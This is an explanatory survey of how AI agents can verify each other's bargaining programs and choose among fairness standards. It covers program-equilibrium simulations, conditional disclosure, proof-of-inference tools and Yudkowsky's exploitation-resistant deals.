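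The researchers also simulated populations in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. Adding two programs to the library, one of which cooperates with everyone except DUPOC, lowered the share that reached full cooperation to 97.5%. The outcomes of two pairings among the original eight programs depend on an open question about the length of proofs. If the main analysis assumes the wrong answer, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

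For partial transparency, each program received a belief about its opponent and a caution level. A program with caution 0.8, for instance, cooperates if it believes there is at least an 80% chance that its opponent is one it would cooperate with. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 to 1. They used two kinds of signal, one that tends to mix up programs that behave alike and one that tends to mix up programs with similar code. The table gives the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

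| Caution level | Signals about behaviour | Signals about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8, with signals about behaviour, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations end in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. These sharp thresholds also depend on the answer assumed to the open question about proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at lower transparency.

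The exact figures are specific to these eight programs, so a designer shouldn't apply them to real agents. The drawback of caution seems more general. A program that requires certainty gets no cooperation until it can identify its opponent exactly, so a sensible level of caution depends on how good the available evidence is.

The experiment leaves out two things that matter for bargaining. Agents cannot show one program and run another, because the signals always come from the program that plays. They also have no dispute over the split, because both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma want the same agreement and none of the eight programs holds out for a better share. The thresholds therefore show when agents can trust each other enough to cooperate, but not whether agents with different ideas of fairness would reach an agreement.

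### Cooperation between similar agents

An agent may be able to cooperate without knowing the other agent's program if it knows how similar the two are. Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that receive a single number measuring how differently the two make the decision at hand. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might see that they came from the same code base.

Their example uses the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first table. Each owner chooses a threshold, and the owner's agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is at most that threshold. The perceived difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent.

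If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0, the noise never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. If B's owner lowers B's threshold to 0.9 so that B sometimes defects, the gap becomes 0.1. B cooperates when its noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time. But A also perceives the gap and cooperates only 90% of the time. In this game B gets 3 whenever A cooperates, plus 1 whenever B defects, so its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.9, which is less than the 3 it would get with a threshold of 1.

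Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium, but so is any other matching pair between 0 and 1. If both owners choose 0.4, each agent cooperates only 40% of the time, and neither owner gains by changing only their own threshold. Thresholds of 0 or below, which make both agents always defect, are also in equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting. With a suitable measure of difference, players who see only a single number can sustain every outcome that gives each of them at least its secure amount, just as they could if they saw each other's full code. The measure can even count an exploiter and its victim as similar, which allows lopsided deals.

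More natural measures rule these out in some games. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, no policy looks closer to a given policy than a copy of it does, and a player can make itself look very different while still making any move. Then, in a symmetric game where each player's move adds a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other does, every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on gives both players the same payoff. This is mainly because a player who gets less can do better by submitting a copy of the other's policy.

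This is one of the few results in which a method of verification also narrows the choice of agreement. It would not settle the data centre dispute, because that game isn't symmetric and naming an arrangement helps only if the other agent names it too.

The researchers also trained neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When two networks took turns adapting to each other from a random start, they generally learned to defect. When the researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents, 26 of 28 pairs reached partly cooperative equilibria. The average payoff across all 28 pairs was about −2.77, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04. Some of this cooperation was lost once the networks began adapting to each other. Networks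 trained this way may also cooperate with opponents that are too different from them, because they have practised only on copies and random policies.

### When one side's strength is hidden

Agents can verify each other's strategies and still fail to agree because one of them knows something the other doesn't. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 proposes a split, and if country 2 rejects it, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

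To see how this leads to war, suppose that the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that country 2 is strong. Fighting is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to a weak one.

- If country 1 offers a share of 0.7, country 2 accepts whether it is strong or weak, and country 1 keeps 0.3.
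- If country 1 offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and leaves it 0.8, but a strong one fights and leaves it 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Country 1's average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.66.

Country 1 therefore offers 0.2, and war follows whenever country 2 is strong. The war is worth 0.7 to country 2 and 0.1 to country 1, so both would have preferred a split of 0.75 for country 2 and 0.25 for country 1.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, a strong country 2 could prove its strength by letting inspectors in, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. Country 1 won't attack while it has to guess which of two locations is the weak one, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would know the location and would have no reason to offer more than 0.7, which country 2 can get by fighting anyway. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors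 out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton make disclosure conditional. Country 2 submits a program that reveals its information only to a program that has committed to giving a strong country 2 the 0.75 share and to not exploiting the weak point. A weak country 2 still receives 0.2, and country 1's average rises from 0.66 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.69. Both countries are willing to submit such programs.

The general result is another folk theorem. Programs that can condition both their moves and their disclosures on each other's code can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player, knowing only its own private information, an expected payoff at least as high as it could get while the others punish it. If every player submits the agreed program, the programs share their information and carry out the agreement. If one player submits a different program, the others withhold their information from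 it and punish it. Every efficient outcome that meets the payoff condition can be sustained this way. Without verifiable disclosure, an agreement would also have to leave no player with a reason to lie about its private information, and in some bargaining problems no efficient agreement does that.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that doesn't require exact code matches. It extends Oesterheld's simulating program, and each copy cooperates or discloses unconditionally with a small probability ε. A player who submits a different program can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

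Open code makes private information harder to protect, since a counterpart that reads an agent's whole program may find its secrets there and disclose none of its own. The modular design helps protect against this. Another proposal is for agents to put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies inspect each other's full code and report only the agreed moves and disclosures, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything more. No mediator has to make decisions, but both sides must be able to verify the box.

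Even after disclosure, when both countries know that country 2 is strong, they can disagree about which share is fair, because any share for country 2 between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than war.

### What verification tools can establish in late 2026

Cryptography can now partly guard against faked code. The owner of a model publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights, and each reply comes with a proof that a model with those weights produced it. Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), it works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, and handles about 110 tokens (pieces of text) per second on one H100 processor. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can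 check it in about 20 seconds. Generating proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally.

FlashProve hides the weights, so an owner can prove which model replied without revealing the model, but it has limits that matter for negotiation. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random sampling. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that a proof checks only one token by default, and that a reply someone has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Someone could cut "We accept the shared schedule if you pay for the extra power" after "schedule", removing the condition, and the reply would still pass.

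Solberg's own system, Sable, proves the whole reply, including where it stops and any random sampling. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds on one processor and costs about 6.4 cents. That cost is trivial beside the value of a large contract, but a counterpart may have to act before the proof arrives. The proofs are large (about 141 MB for that request) and would leak private weights after about 20,000 uses, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Sable also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose most likely next token differs from the original's at about 14% of positions, so tests of the original don't carry over exactly to the version a counterpart can verify.

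Other methods take less computation but require more trust or prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme that commits to a full record of the computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of the same model. Revealing so little saves time, but a single check may miss tampering off that path. Solberg lists several alternatives to proof. Secure hardware can attest to the code it ran if both sides trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* is an example of work on this approach. Another party can rerun the computation, but that party needs the weights and must be honest. Statistical fingerprints of a run give only an approximate check, and the checker also needs the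 model.

Establishing which model is running is the most achievable of these goals. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as technically tractable with current methods. A user or auditor could then check that the running model is the one that outside evaluators tested. In bargaining, this gives test results some value as evidence, because an agent can at least confirm that they describe the model it is dealing with.

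A proof of execution does not show how the same weights would answer a different offer, which FairBot and similar programs must determine, or whether the owner will act on the reply. To predict a network's answers from its weights, a counterpart would need interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a network's internal computations. Duclaux and colleagues hope that future work on such tools will help agents reason about each other's behaviour. A designer who wants others to be able to verify the agent's bargaining policy now should put that policy in a small program and use the network only to supply inputs. Solberg notes that the computing needed to prove a computation can grow in proportion to its size, so proving that the small program ran should take far less computing than proving a run of the network. The counterpart would still need some way to check the inputs the network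 supplies.

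## Choosing a standard of fairness

Even if A and B can fully verify each other's bargaining policies, each policy still needs a rule for choosing an agreement. A fairness standard is one such rule. It takes the payoffs of the possible agreements and the fallback outcome and selects a single outcome, called the fair point.

Economists have proposed many such rules, and four come up most often. Recent work on AI agents still treats the choice among them as open. For example, *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) describes fairness as dependent on context and compares all four.

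### Four rules and their answers

Let x_A and x_B be the payoffs under an agreement, and d_A and d_B the fallback payoffs. Let m_A be the most A could get from any agreement that leaves B no worse off than the fallback, and m_B the same for B. In his survey of the field, Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, defines the rules in essentially this way:

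- The **Nash** rule maximises (x_A − d_A) × (x_B − d_B), the product of the two gains.
- The **Kalai–Smorodinsky** rule takes the best agreement where (x_A − d_A) / (m_A − d_A) = (x_B − d_B) / (m_B − d_B), so each agent gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain.
- The **egalitarian** rule takes the best agreement where x_A − d_A = x_B − d_B, so the gains are equal.
- The **utilitarian** rule maximises x_A + x_B.

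The utilitarian rule ignores the fallback and can leave an agent below it, so a designer who uses it should exclude such agreements.

In the data centre, the payoffs to A and B are (10, 0) if A has priority, (8, 6) under the shared schedule, (0, 8) if B has priority and (0, 0) under the fallback. The Nash product peaks at 48 under the shared schedule and falls in both directions along the frontier, for instance to 27 at (9, 3) and 28 at (4, 7).

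The maximum payoffs are 10 for A and 8 for B, so Kalai–Smorodinsky requires B to get 0.8 times as much as A. On the part of the frontier between the shared schedule and priority for B, x_B = 8 − x_A/4. Setting this equal to 0.8x_A gives x_A ≈ 7.62 and x_B ≈ 6.10, about 76% of each agent's maximum. The egalitarian rule sets x_A = 8 − x_A/4, which gives each agent 6.4. The utilitarian rule selects the shared schedule because its total payoff is 14, compared with 10 for priority for A and 8 for priority for B.

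| Rule | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8 | 6 | Shared schedule |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.62 | 6.10 | Shared schedule 95% of the time, otherwise priority for B |
| Egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | Shared schedule 80% of the time, otherwise priority for B |
| Utilitarian | 8 | 6 | Shared schedule |

A does best under the Nash and utilitarian rules and worst under the egalitarian rule, while the reverse is true for B. Each owner can therefore choose the rule that gives their side the best outcome and still defend it as fair.

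### The axioms behind the first two rules

The usual way to defend a rule is to list conditions that any fair rule should meet, then prove that only one rule meets them all. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, introduced this method. In Kıbrıs's statement, Nash's conditions are:

- *Pareto optimality*: the fair point is on the Pareto frontier.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same payoff.
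- *Scale invariance*: multiplying an agent's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement.
- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements become unavailable but the fair point remains available, it is still the fair point.

Only the Nash rule meets all four, and the data centre is enough to show why.

1. Divide A's payoffs by 8 and B's by 6, which scale invariance allows. The shared schedule is now worth (1, 1), priority for A (1.25, 0) and priority for B (0, 1.33).
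2. No agreement now has a total above 2. Imagine a larger problem in which the agents can choose any payoffs of at least 0 that add up to 2 or less.
3. This larger problem is symmetric, so its fair point must be (1, 1).
4. Returning to the real problem removes some agreements but keeps (1, 1). By contraction independence, the fair point is still (1, 1), the shared schedule.

The last step is the controversial one. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity. Under this condition, an agent should not end up with less when new agreements become available and the other agent's maximum payoff stays the same.

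The Nash rule violates this condition. Suppose an engineer finds a fourth arrangement, worth 10 to A and 5 to B. Neither agent has lost an option, and their maximum payoffs are still 10 and 8. But the product at the new arrangement is 50, so the Nash rule now selects it and B's payoff drops from 6 to 5, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky point stays the same.

The proof for Kalai–Smorodinsky starts by dividing each agent's payoffs by its maximum, so that both maximums are 1 and the proposed fair point is about (0.76, 0.76). The next step is a smaller problem whose only options are that point, each agent's favourite, the fallback and lotteries among them. This problem is symmetric, and the proposed point is fair in it. Restoring the other agreements leaves both maximums at 1, so neither agent may lose. The point is on the frontier, so neither can gain without the other losing, and it remains the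 fair point.

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, options nobody intends to use can change the result. If the data centre banned absolute priority for A, A's maximum would fall from 10 to 8 and the rule's outcome would move from (7.62, 6.10) to (6.4, 6.4). The Nash rule would still pick the shared schedule. An owner can exploit this by adding options. If A could add an arrangement worth 12 to itself and nothing to B, A's payoff under this rule would rise to 8.31. A designer who chooses it should therefore control who can add arrangements to the list.

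Models of how negotiations proceed also support the Nash rule. In a result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that Kıbrıs describes, two players take turns making offers, and their equilibrium agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Selfish bargainers could therefore reach the Nash solution without caring about fairness, at least if they follow that procedure and know each other's payoffs.

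Symmetry can also be disputed. Nash interpreted it as equal bargaining skill, and an owner who thinks their agent has a stronger position may reject it. Dropping symmetry leaves a family of weighted rules, which maximise (x_A − d_A)^p × (x_B − d_B)^(1−p), where p is A's bargaining power. In the data centre, every weighted rule with p between 0.25 and 0.8 gives the shared schedule, so symmetry may not be worth disputing there.

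### When payoffs have no common scale

Suppose B's owner doubles every number in B's column, which leaves B's preferences unchanged. The arrangements are now worth (10, 0), (8, 12) and (0, 16). Every Nash product doubles, so the shared schedule still has the largest. B's payoff from each lottery and B's maximum payoff both double, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is still the same lottery.

The egalitarian point moves to the segment between the shared schedule and priority for A, where x_B = 60 − 6x_A, and each agent gets about 8.57. A's payoff rises from 6.4 to 8.57, while B's falls from 6.4 to 4.29 on the original scale.

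The utilitarian rule still picks the shared schedule after doubling, but only because that schedule has the highest total by a wide margin. If B's owner multiplies B's original payoffs by five, the totals become 10, 38 and 40. The rule then chooses priority for B, and A gets nothing.

Both rules therefore reward an owner for misstating the scale of an agent's payoffs. Under the egalitarian rule, B's owner gains by understating B's payoffs. Halving the reported payoffs raises B's true payoff from 6.4 to 7.11. Under the utilitarian rule, B's owner gains by exaggerating them. Reading the other agent's code does not solve this, because the code may really use a scale that its owner chose to gain an advantage.

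Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the split between bargaining rules to two views of payoffs. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, payoffs represent only each agent's own preferences, while under the egalitarian and utilitarian rules they measure something concrete and comparable between agents, such as willingness to pay.

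Rescaling both agents' payoffs to run from 0 to 1 amounts to choosing another standard of fairness, though it may look neutral. In the data centre, the egalitarian rule on that scale gives exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky point. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but reason alike, argues against reaching a compromise by normalising payoffs. Some methods, such as scaling by variance, might leave a participant worse off than without the compromise.

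Agents can still gain from some kinds of misreporting under a scale-invariant rule. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, so the Nash rule gives t = 1/2. If the candidate is more risk-averse and its payoff is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3 under the Nash rule and to 0.38 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Both rules give a more risk-averse agent a worse deal, so each owner has a reason to make its agent look less risk-averse than it is.

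Money can remove much of the disagreement. Nash showed that if payoffs are roughly proportional to money and the parties can pay each other, his solution gives them equal profits. Suppose the data centre payoffs were in dollars. The agents would use the shared schedule, which is worth $14 in total, and A would pay B $1, leaving each with $7. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same answer, because either agent could get at most $14 and the frontier is symmetric. The utilitarian rule accepts any division of the $14. Where side payments are possible, allowing them may do more good than refining the fairness standard.

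### Will agents settle on one standard?

Perhaps one standard of fairness stands out, so designers need not agree on one in advance. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. The forum post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* concedes that payoffs have no canonical even split and assumes a "magical" definition of fairness. It describes a bargaining policy meant to give every agent a reason to follow a "Galactic Schelling Point".

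*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that the Nash bargaining solution may be a good focal point. A bargaining solution can rest on a few plausible axioms that agents everywhere might accept, and if humans adopt a simple solution, similar agents plausibly will too.

A result by Eric van Damme, which Kıbrıs describes, also supports the Nash rule. Each player names a bargaining rule. If the rules pick different outcomes, neither player may get more than its own rule gave it, and the players apply both rules again to the remaining outcomes. Suppose A names the Nash rule and B names Kalai–Smorodinsky. A's share is then capped at 8 and B's at 6.10. Under these caps, the Nash rule still picks (8, 6), but Kalai–Smorodinsky gives B only 6.02, then 6.01 in the next round. The process converges to (8, 6). For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both players to name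 the Nash rule. However, the result depends on both players having already accepted this procedure, which they might also disagree about.

There are reasons to doubt that agents will converge on one rule. Equal gains are simpler to explain than the largest product, and each of the first three rules has its own uniqueness theorem. The egalitarian rule's theorem relies on a stronger condition, that making new agreements possible never leaves anyone worse off. Kıbrıs remarks that different applications may call for different axioms, and people in bargaining experiments have not consistently followed any one model. Owners also have a stake in which rule is chosen, as the opposite rankings in the data centre example show.

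*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that cooperation can fail even when both sides can see the payoffs, if one uses the Nash solution and the other Kalai–Smorodinsky. In the data centre example, the two solutions differ by only 0.38 for A and 0.10 for B, but both programs would get 0 if each insisted on a different one.

### Agents trained towards different standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tests this kind of failure in learning agents. It uses the term "normative disagreement" for cases where designers separately train agents on incompatible welfare functions, which are formulas that score how good an outcome is for the group.

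They compared two games that have one obvious form of cooperation with two that have several. The first two were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players on a grid cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. The other two were asymmetric bargaining problems. In one of these, two players repeatedly choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. The utilitarian rule favours Bach, the egalitarian rule favours Stravinsky, and the Nash rule favours a fair coin toss between them.

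The other was a modified Coin Game. The players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the same colour can collect a "disagreement" coin. Always collecting the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but one player benefits more from it. A standard that penalises inequality lets the other player occasionally take a disagreement coin without retaliation.

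Some agents used a learning method called LOLA, which accounts for how the opponent will learn but has no explicit welfare function. Others used a version of tit for tat, in which an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the opponent for defecting. The researchers trained the tit-for-tat agents with one of two welfare functions, either the total reward or the total reward minus a penalty for inequality, then paired agents from separate training runs.

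In the two games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. The table gives the tit-for-tat agents' scores in the modified Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the outcome was the best possible by at least one of the two standards.

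| One agent's standard | Other agent: utilitarian | Other agent: inequity-averse | Other agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two standards, utilitarian and inequity-averse, scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 with the roles swapped, probably because one player gains less than the other from the cooperation coin. If that player is inequity-averse, it takes disagreement coins as compensation, and its utilitarian partner treats this as defection and punishes it. If that player is utilitarian, it never takes compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish. Testing only one arrangement would have shown either almost total failure or almost no problem.

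The agents in the last row and column could switch standards when they detected the opponent following a different one. Making the inequity-averse agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making the utilitarian agent flexible raised it to 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of any opponent that accepts only one, so each owner has a reason to build an inflexible agent and let the other owner's agent adapt.

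Stastny and colleagues also prove a limit on how well two agents can do if each follows an equilibrium policy for its own standard. Suppose A follows the Nash rule and B the egalitarian rule in a repeated version of the data centre. A can average at most 6.4. If A's policy earned more than that against B's egalitarian policy, A would have a reason to abandon the egalitarian agreement, so that agreement would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, B can average at most 6. Even (6.4, 6) is below the frontier, and the agents may do worse.

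This is early evidence from small games. Each agent knew the other's rewards, the researchers supplied the two welfare functions, and the agents could not read each other's policies. The results show that separately trained agents can fail in this way, but not how often commercial systems would.

### What later experiments found

Later work has mostly used large language models, which rarely have an explicit welfare function. They seem to reach agreement more often than the 2021 agents did. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) gave models greedy, fair or selfless beliefs and had them play ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Pairs with fair beliefs always agreed in all six models, and even pairs with greedy beliefs agreed 93.7% of the time.

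Agents can agree often and still reach poor agreements. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) measured buyers and sellers on 160 tasks and found that models reach agreement easily, but their agreements often miss the Pareto frontier, are inequitable, or both. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, people made concessions out of fairness, and agents programmed to maximise their gains often rejected offers, yet total gains were similar. An agent that accepts most offers will rarely deadlock, but its owner may get a bad deal.

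*Sharing the Road* (2026) also found an effect of roles when language models bargained over road space for autonomous and human-driven vehicles. When only one side had a fairness objective, the agreement rate differed by 28.89 percentage points depending on which side had it. Removing the agents' knowledge of traffic reduced the gap to 15.56 points, so an agent's knowledge can change the effect of telling it to be fair.

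Models trained on similar text may share some sense of fairness, but a designer can't count on it surviving further training. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) reviews earlier studies and reports that language models' fairness in bargaining comes from pretraining and is not guaranteed. Prompts that push a model to maximise reward are associated with more fairness violations, and in one well-known negotiation task, fine-tuning for reward destroyed the symmetry between the two sides. The paper concludes that designers should enforce fairness constraints while the system runs, which fits the earlier advice to put the bargaining policy in a small readable program.

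### What the designer should write down

The instruction "be fair" is too vague for a program to follow or a counterpart to verify. The designer first has to name a standard and the set of agreements it applies to. The Nash rule is the best default for agents whose owners share no unit of value. Its result does not depend on the payoff scale or on options nobody would choose, and it has the strongest claim to be focal. The egalitarian rule is reasonable when payoffs are in money or another unit both owners accept.

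The payoff scale comes next, including its unit and the source of its numbers. The scale matters even under the Nash rule, because an agent's attitude to risk affects its share. A counterpart should be able to see whether the program calculates payoffs from something observable, such as completed jobs, or uses whatever numbers the owner enters.

The fallback also needs a definition. Suppose A could rent a slower machine if talks failed, which would be worth 4 to A. The Nash outcome would still be (8, 6), but the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome would shift to about (8.32, 5.04) and the egalitarian outcome to (8.5, 4.5). The agents may also disagree about what would happen without a deal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the example of Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. In one version, if one player dares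 and the other swerves, the first gets 5 and the second gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who dares is worth 3 to each. If each expects the other to swerve by default, each expects 5 and refuses the coin toss, even though they could make it binding. The specification should therefore define how to calculate the fallback and what evidence can change it, particularly since threats can change it too.

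Finally, the designer must decide how much deviation to tolerate. If A uses the Nash rule but accepts anything within 5% of its fair payoff of 8, it will take 7.6 or more. It will then accept B's Kalai–Smorodinsky proposal of 7.62, avoiding a breakdown over 0.38, but still reject the egalitarian proposal of 6.4. However, B can read this tolerance in A's code and offer exactly 7.6, whatever B thinks is fair. A fixed tolerance should therefore be small unless the other side also loses something when A accepts less than its fair payoff.

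## Responding to an agent with a different standard of fairness

A small fixed tolerance can cover a gap of 0.38, but not the gap between the Nash rule and the egalitarian rule. Strict agents with different standards get nothing, and an agent that accepts any standard encourages greedy claims. Several proposals avoid both problems by letting the agents reach a deal somewhat below the Pareto frontier, so that neither gains by asking for more than the other thinks fair.

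### Unfair deals that are safe to accept

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the first of these proposals in 2013, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In a version of its example, Alice and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma for four rounds and can read each other's code. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

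| Over four rounds | Payoff to Alice | Payoff to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 12 | 12 |
| Both always defect (the fallback) | 8 | 8 |
| Alice always cooperates, Bob defects once | 9 | 14 |

Alice thinks (12, 12) is fair, and Bob offers her (9, 14). Accepting would give her 9 instead of the fallback of 8, but if her program accepts this offer, Bob has no reason to offer her anything better, and neither does anyone else who reads her code. If it refuses, Bob gets 8 if he insists and 12 if he agrees to her terms.

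Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that (12, 12) favours Alice and that (11, 13) is fair, so he isn't trying to exploit her. (Yudkowsky's figure of 13 is slightly too high, because Bob can get at most 12⅔ in this game if Alice gets 11, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Alice should still refuse (11, 13), since accepting it would reward people for adopting Bob's standard.

But she can safely accept (10, 11). Bob gets 11, less than the 12 he would have got by accepting her standard, so he has gained nothing by holding out. Similarly, Bob can accept it because Alice gets less than the 11 he thought she deserved. Both prefer it to (8, 8). Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the outcome you consider fair.

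To find such a deal, each agent writes a list of deals that starts at its fair point. Each later deal is worse for the agent and slightly worse for the other side. In Yudkowsky's example, (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), the agent gives up 2 at each step and the other side loses 1. With the same 2-to-1 ratio, Alice's list runs from (12, 12) through (11, 11.5) to (10, 11). Bob's runs from (11, 13) through (10.5, 12) to (10, 11), where the two lists meet. An agent should end its list well above the fallback if the deals become too skewed. If the lists don't meet, both sides get the fallback.

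Bob's payoff falls as his claim becomes greedier, if Alice keeps the same list:

| Bob's fair point | Result |
|---|---|
| (12, 12) | (12, 12) |
| (11, 12⅔) | about (10.2, 11.1) |
| (9, 14) | The lists don't meet, so (8, 8) |

Alice must not write a gentler list for agents who claim more extreme standards, because that would reward greedy claims again. She also has no reason to adopt a standard that is too generous to others, because an opponent could exploit it. Each agent therefore does best with the standard it expects others to hold.

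### How large should the penalty be?

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested a simpler rule under which each side gets what the other thinks it deserves. Alice gets the 11 that Bob considers fair for her, and Bob gets the 12 that Alice considers fair for him. Both do better at (11, 12) than at (10, 11).

Suppose that in the data centre A holds the Nash standard, whose fair point is (8, 6), and B holds the egalitarian standard, whose fair point is (6.4, 6.4). Armstrong's rule gives A 6.4 and B 6. The agents can reach (6.4, 6) with no risk of breakdown through a lottery that chooses the shared schedule 71% of the time, priority for B 22% of the time and priority for A 7% of the time. Armstrong argued in the same discussion that this outcome is the best the agents can do if neither may get more than the other thinks fair.

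Other participants in the discussion objected that Armstrong's rule gives agents no incentive to be reasonable. Bob's standard affects only Alice's payoff. He gets 12 whether he claims that (12, 12) is fair or that (9, 14) is, but the second claim lowers Alice's payoff by 3. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever is worst for others when their own payoff is the same either way. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness would deter pirates. Bob could also bargain with his standard, offering to raise what Alice gets if she raises what he gets.

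The argument against a penalty is that it also leaves honest agents worse off. Armstrong's rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty set to zero, which is best for both agents when they sincerely disagree. The commenter who worried about pirates expected the penalty to shrink towards zero between highly intelligent agents that can read each other's decision procedures perfectly.

A stronger reason for a penalty is that some agents will accept an exploitative deal. Suppose most B-type agents are firm and hold the Nash standard, but a few are soft and accept anything. A's owner considers claiming that (9, 3) is fair. Without a penalty, the claim gives A 8 against a firm agent, the same as honesty would, and 9 against a soft one, so A benefits from the claim if there are any soft agents. The table shows what happens when both sides apply a penalty. At a rate of 0.1, the other side loses 0.1 for each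 unit an agent gives up.

| Penalty rate | Result when A honestly holds Nash and B egalitarian | Share of soft agents needed for A to gain by claiming (9, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (6.4, 6) | Any |
| 0.1 | (6.34, 5.83) | 24% |
| 0.5 | (5.6, 4.8) | 70% |

A rate of 0.1 looks like a good tradeoff here. It lowers each honest agent's payoff by less than 0.2 and makes this greedy claim unprofitable unless nearly a quarter of the population is soft. But the rate relates A's payoffs to B's, so it has to change if B's owner rescales B's payoffs.

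### Does an acceptable outcome always exist?

Yudkowsky's argument is informal and covers two players. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proves that a version of the procedure always has an answer, for any number of players. Garrabrant did this work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon.

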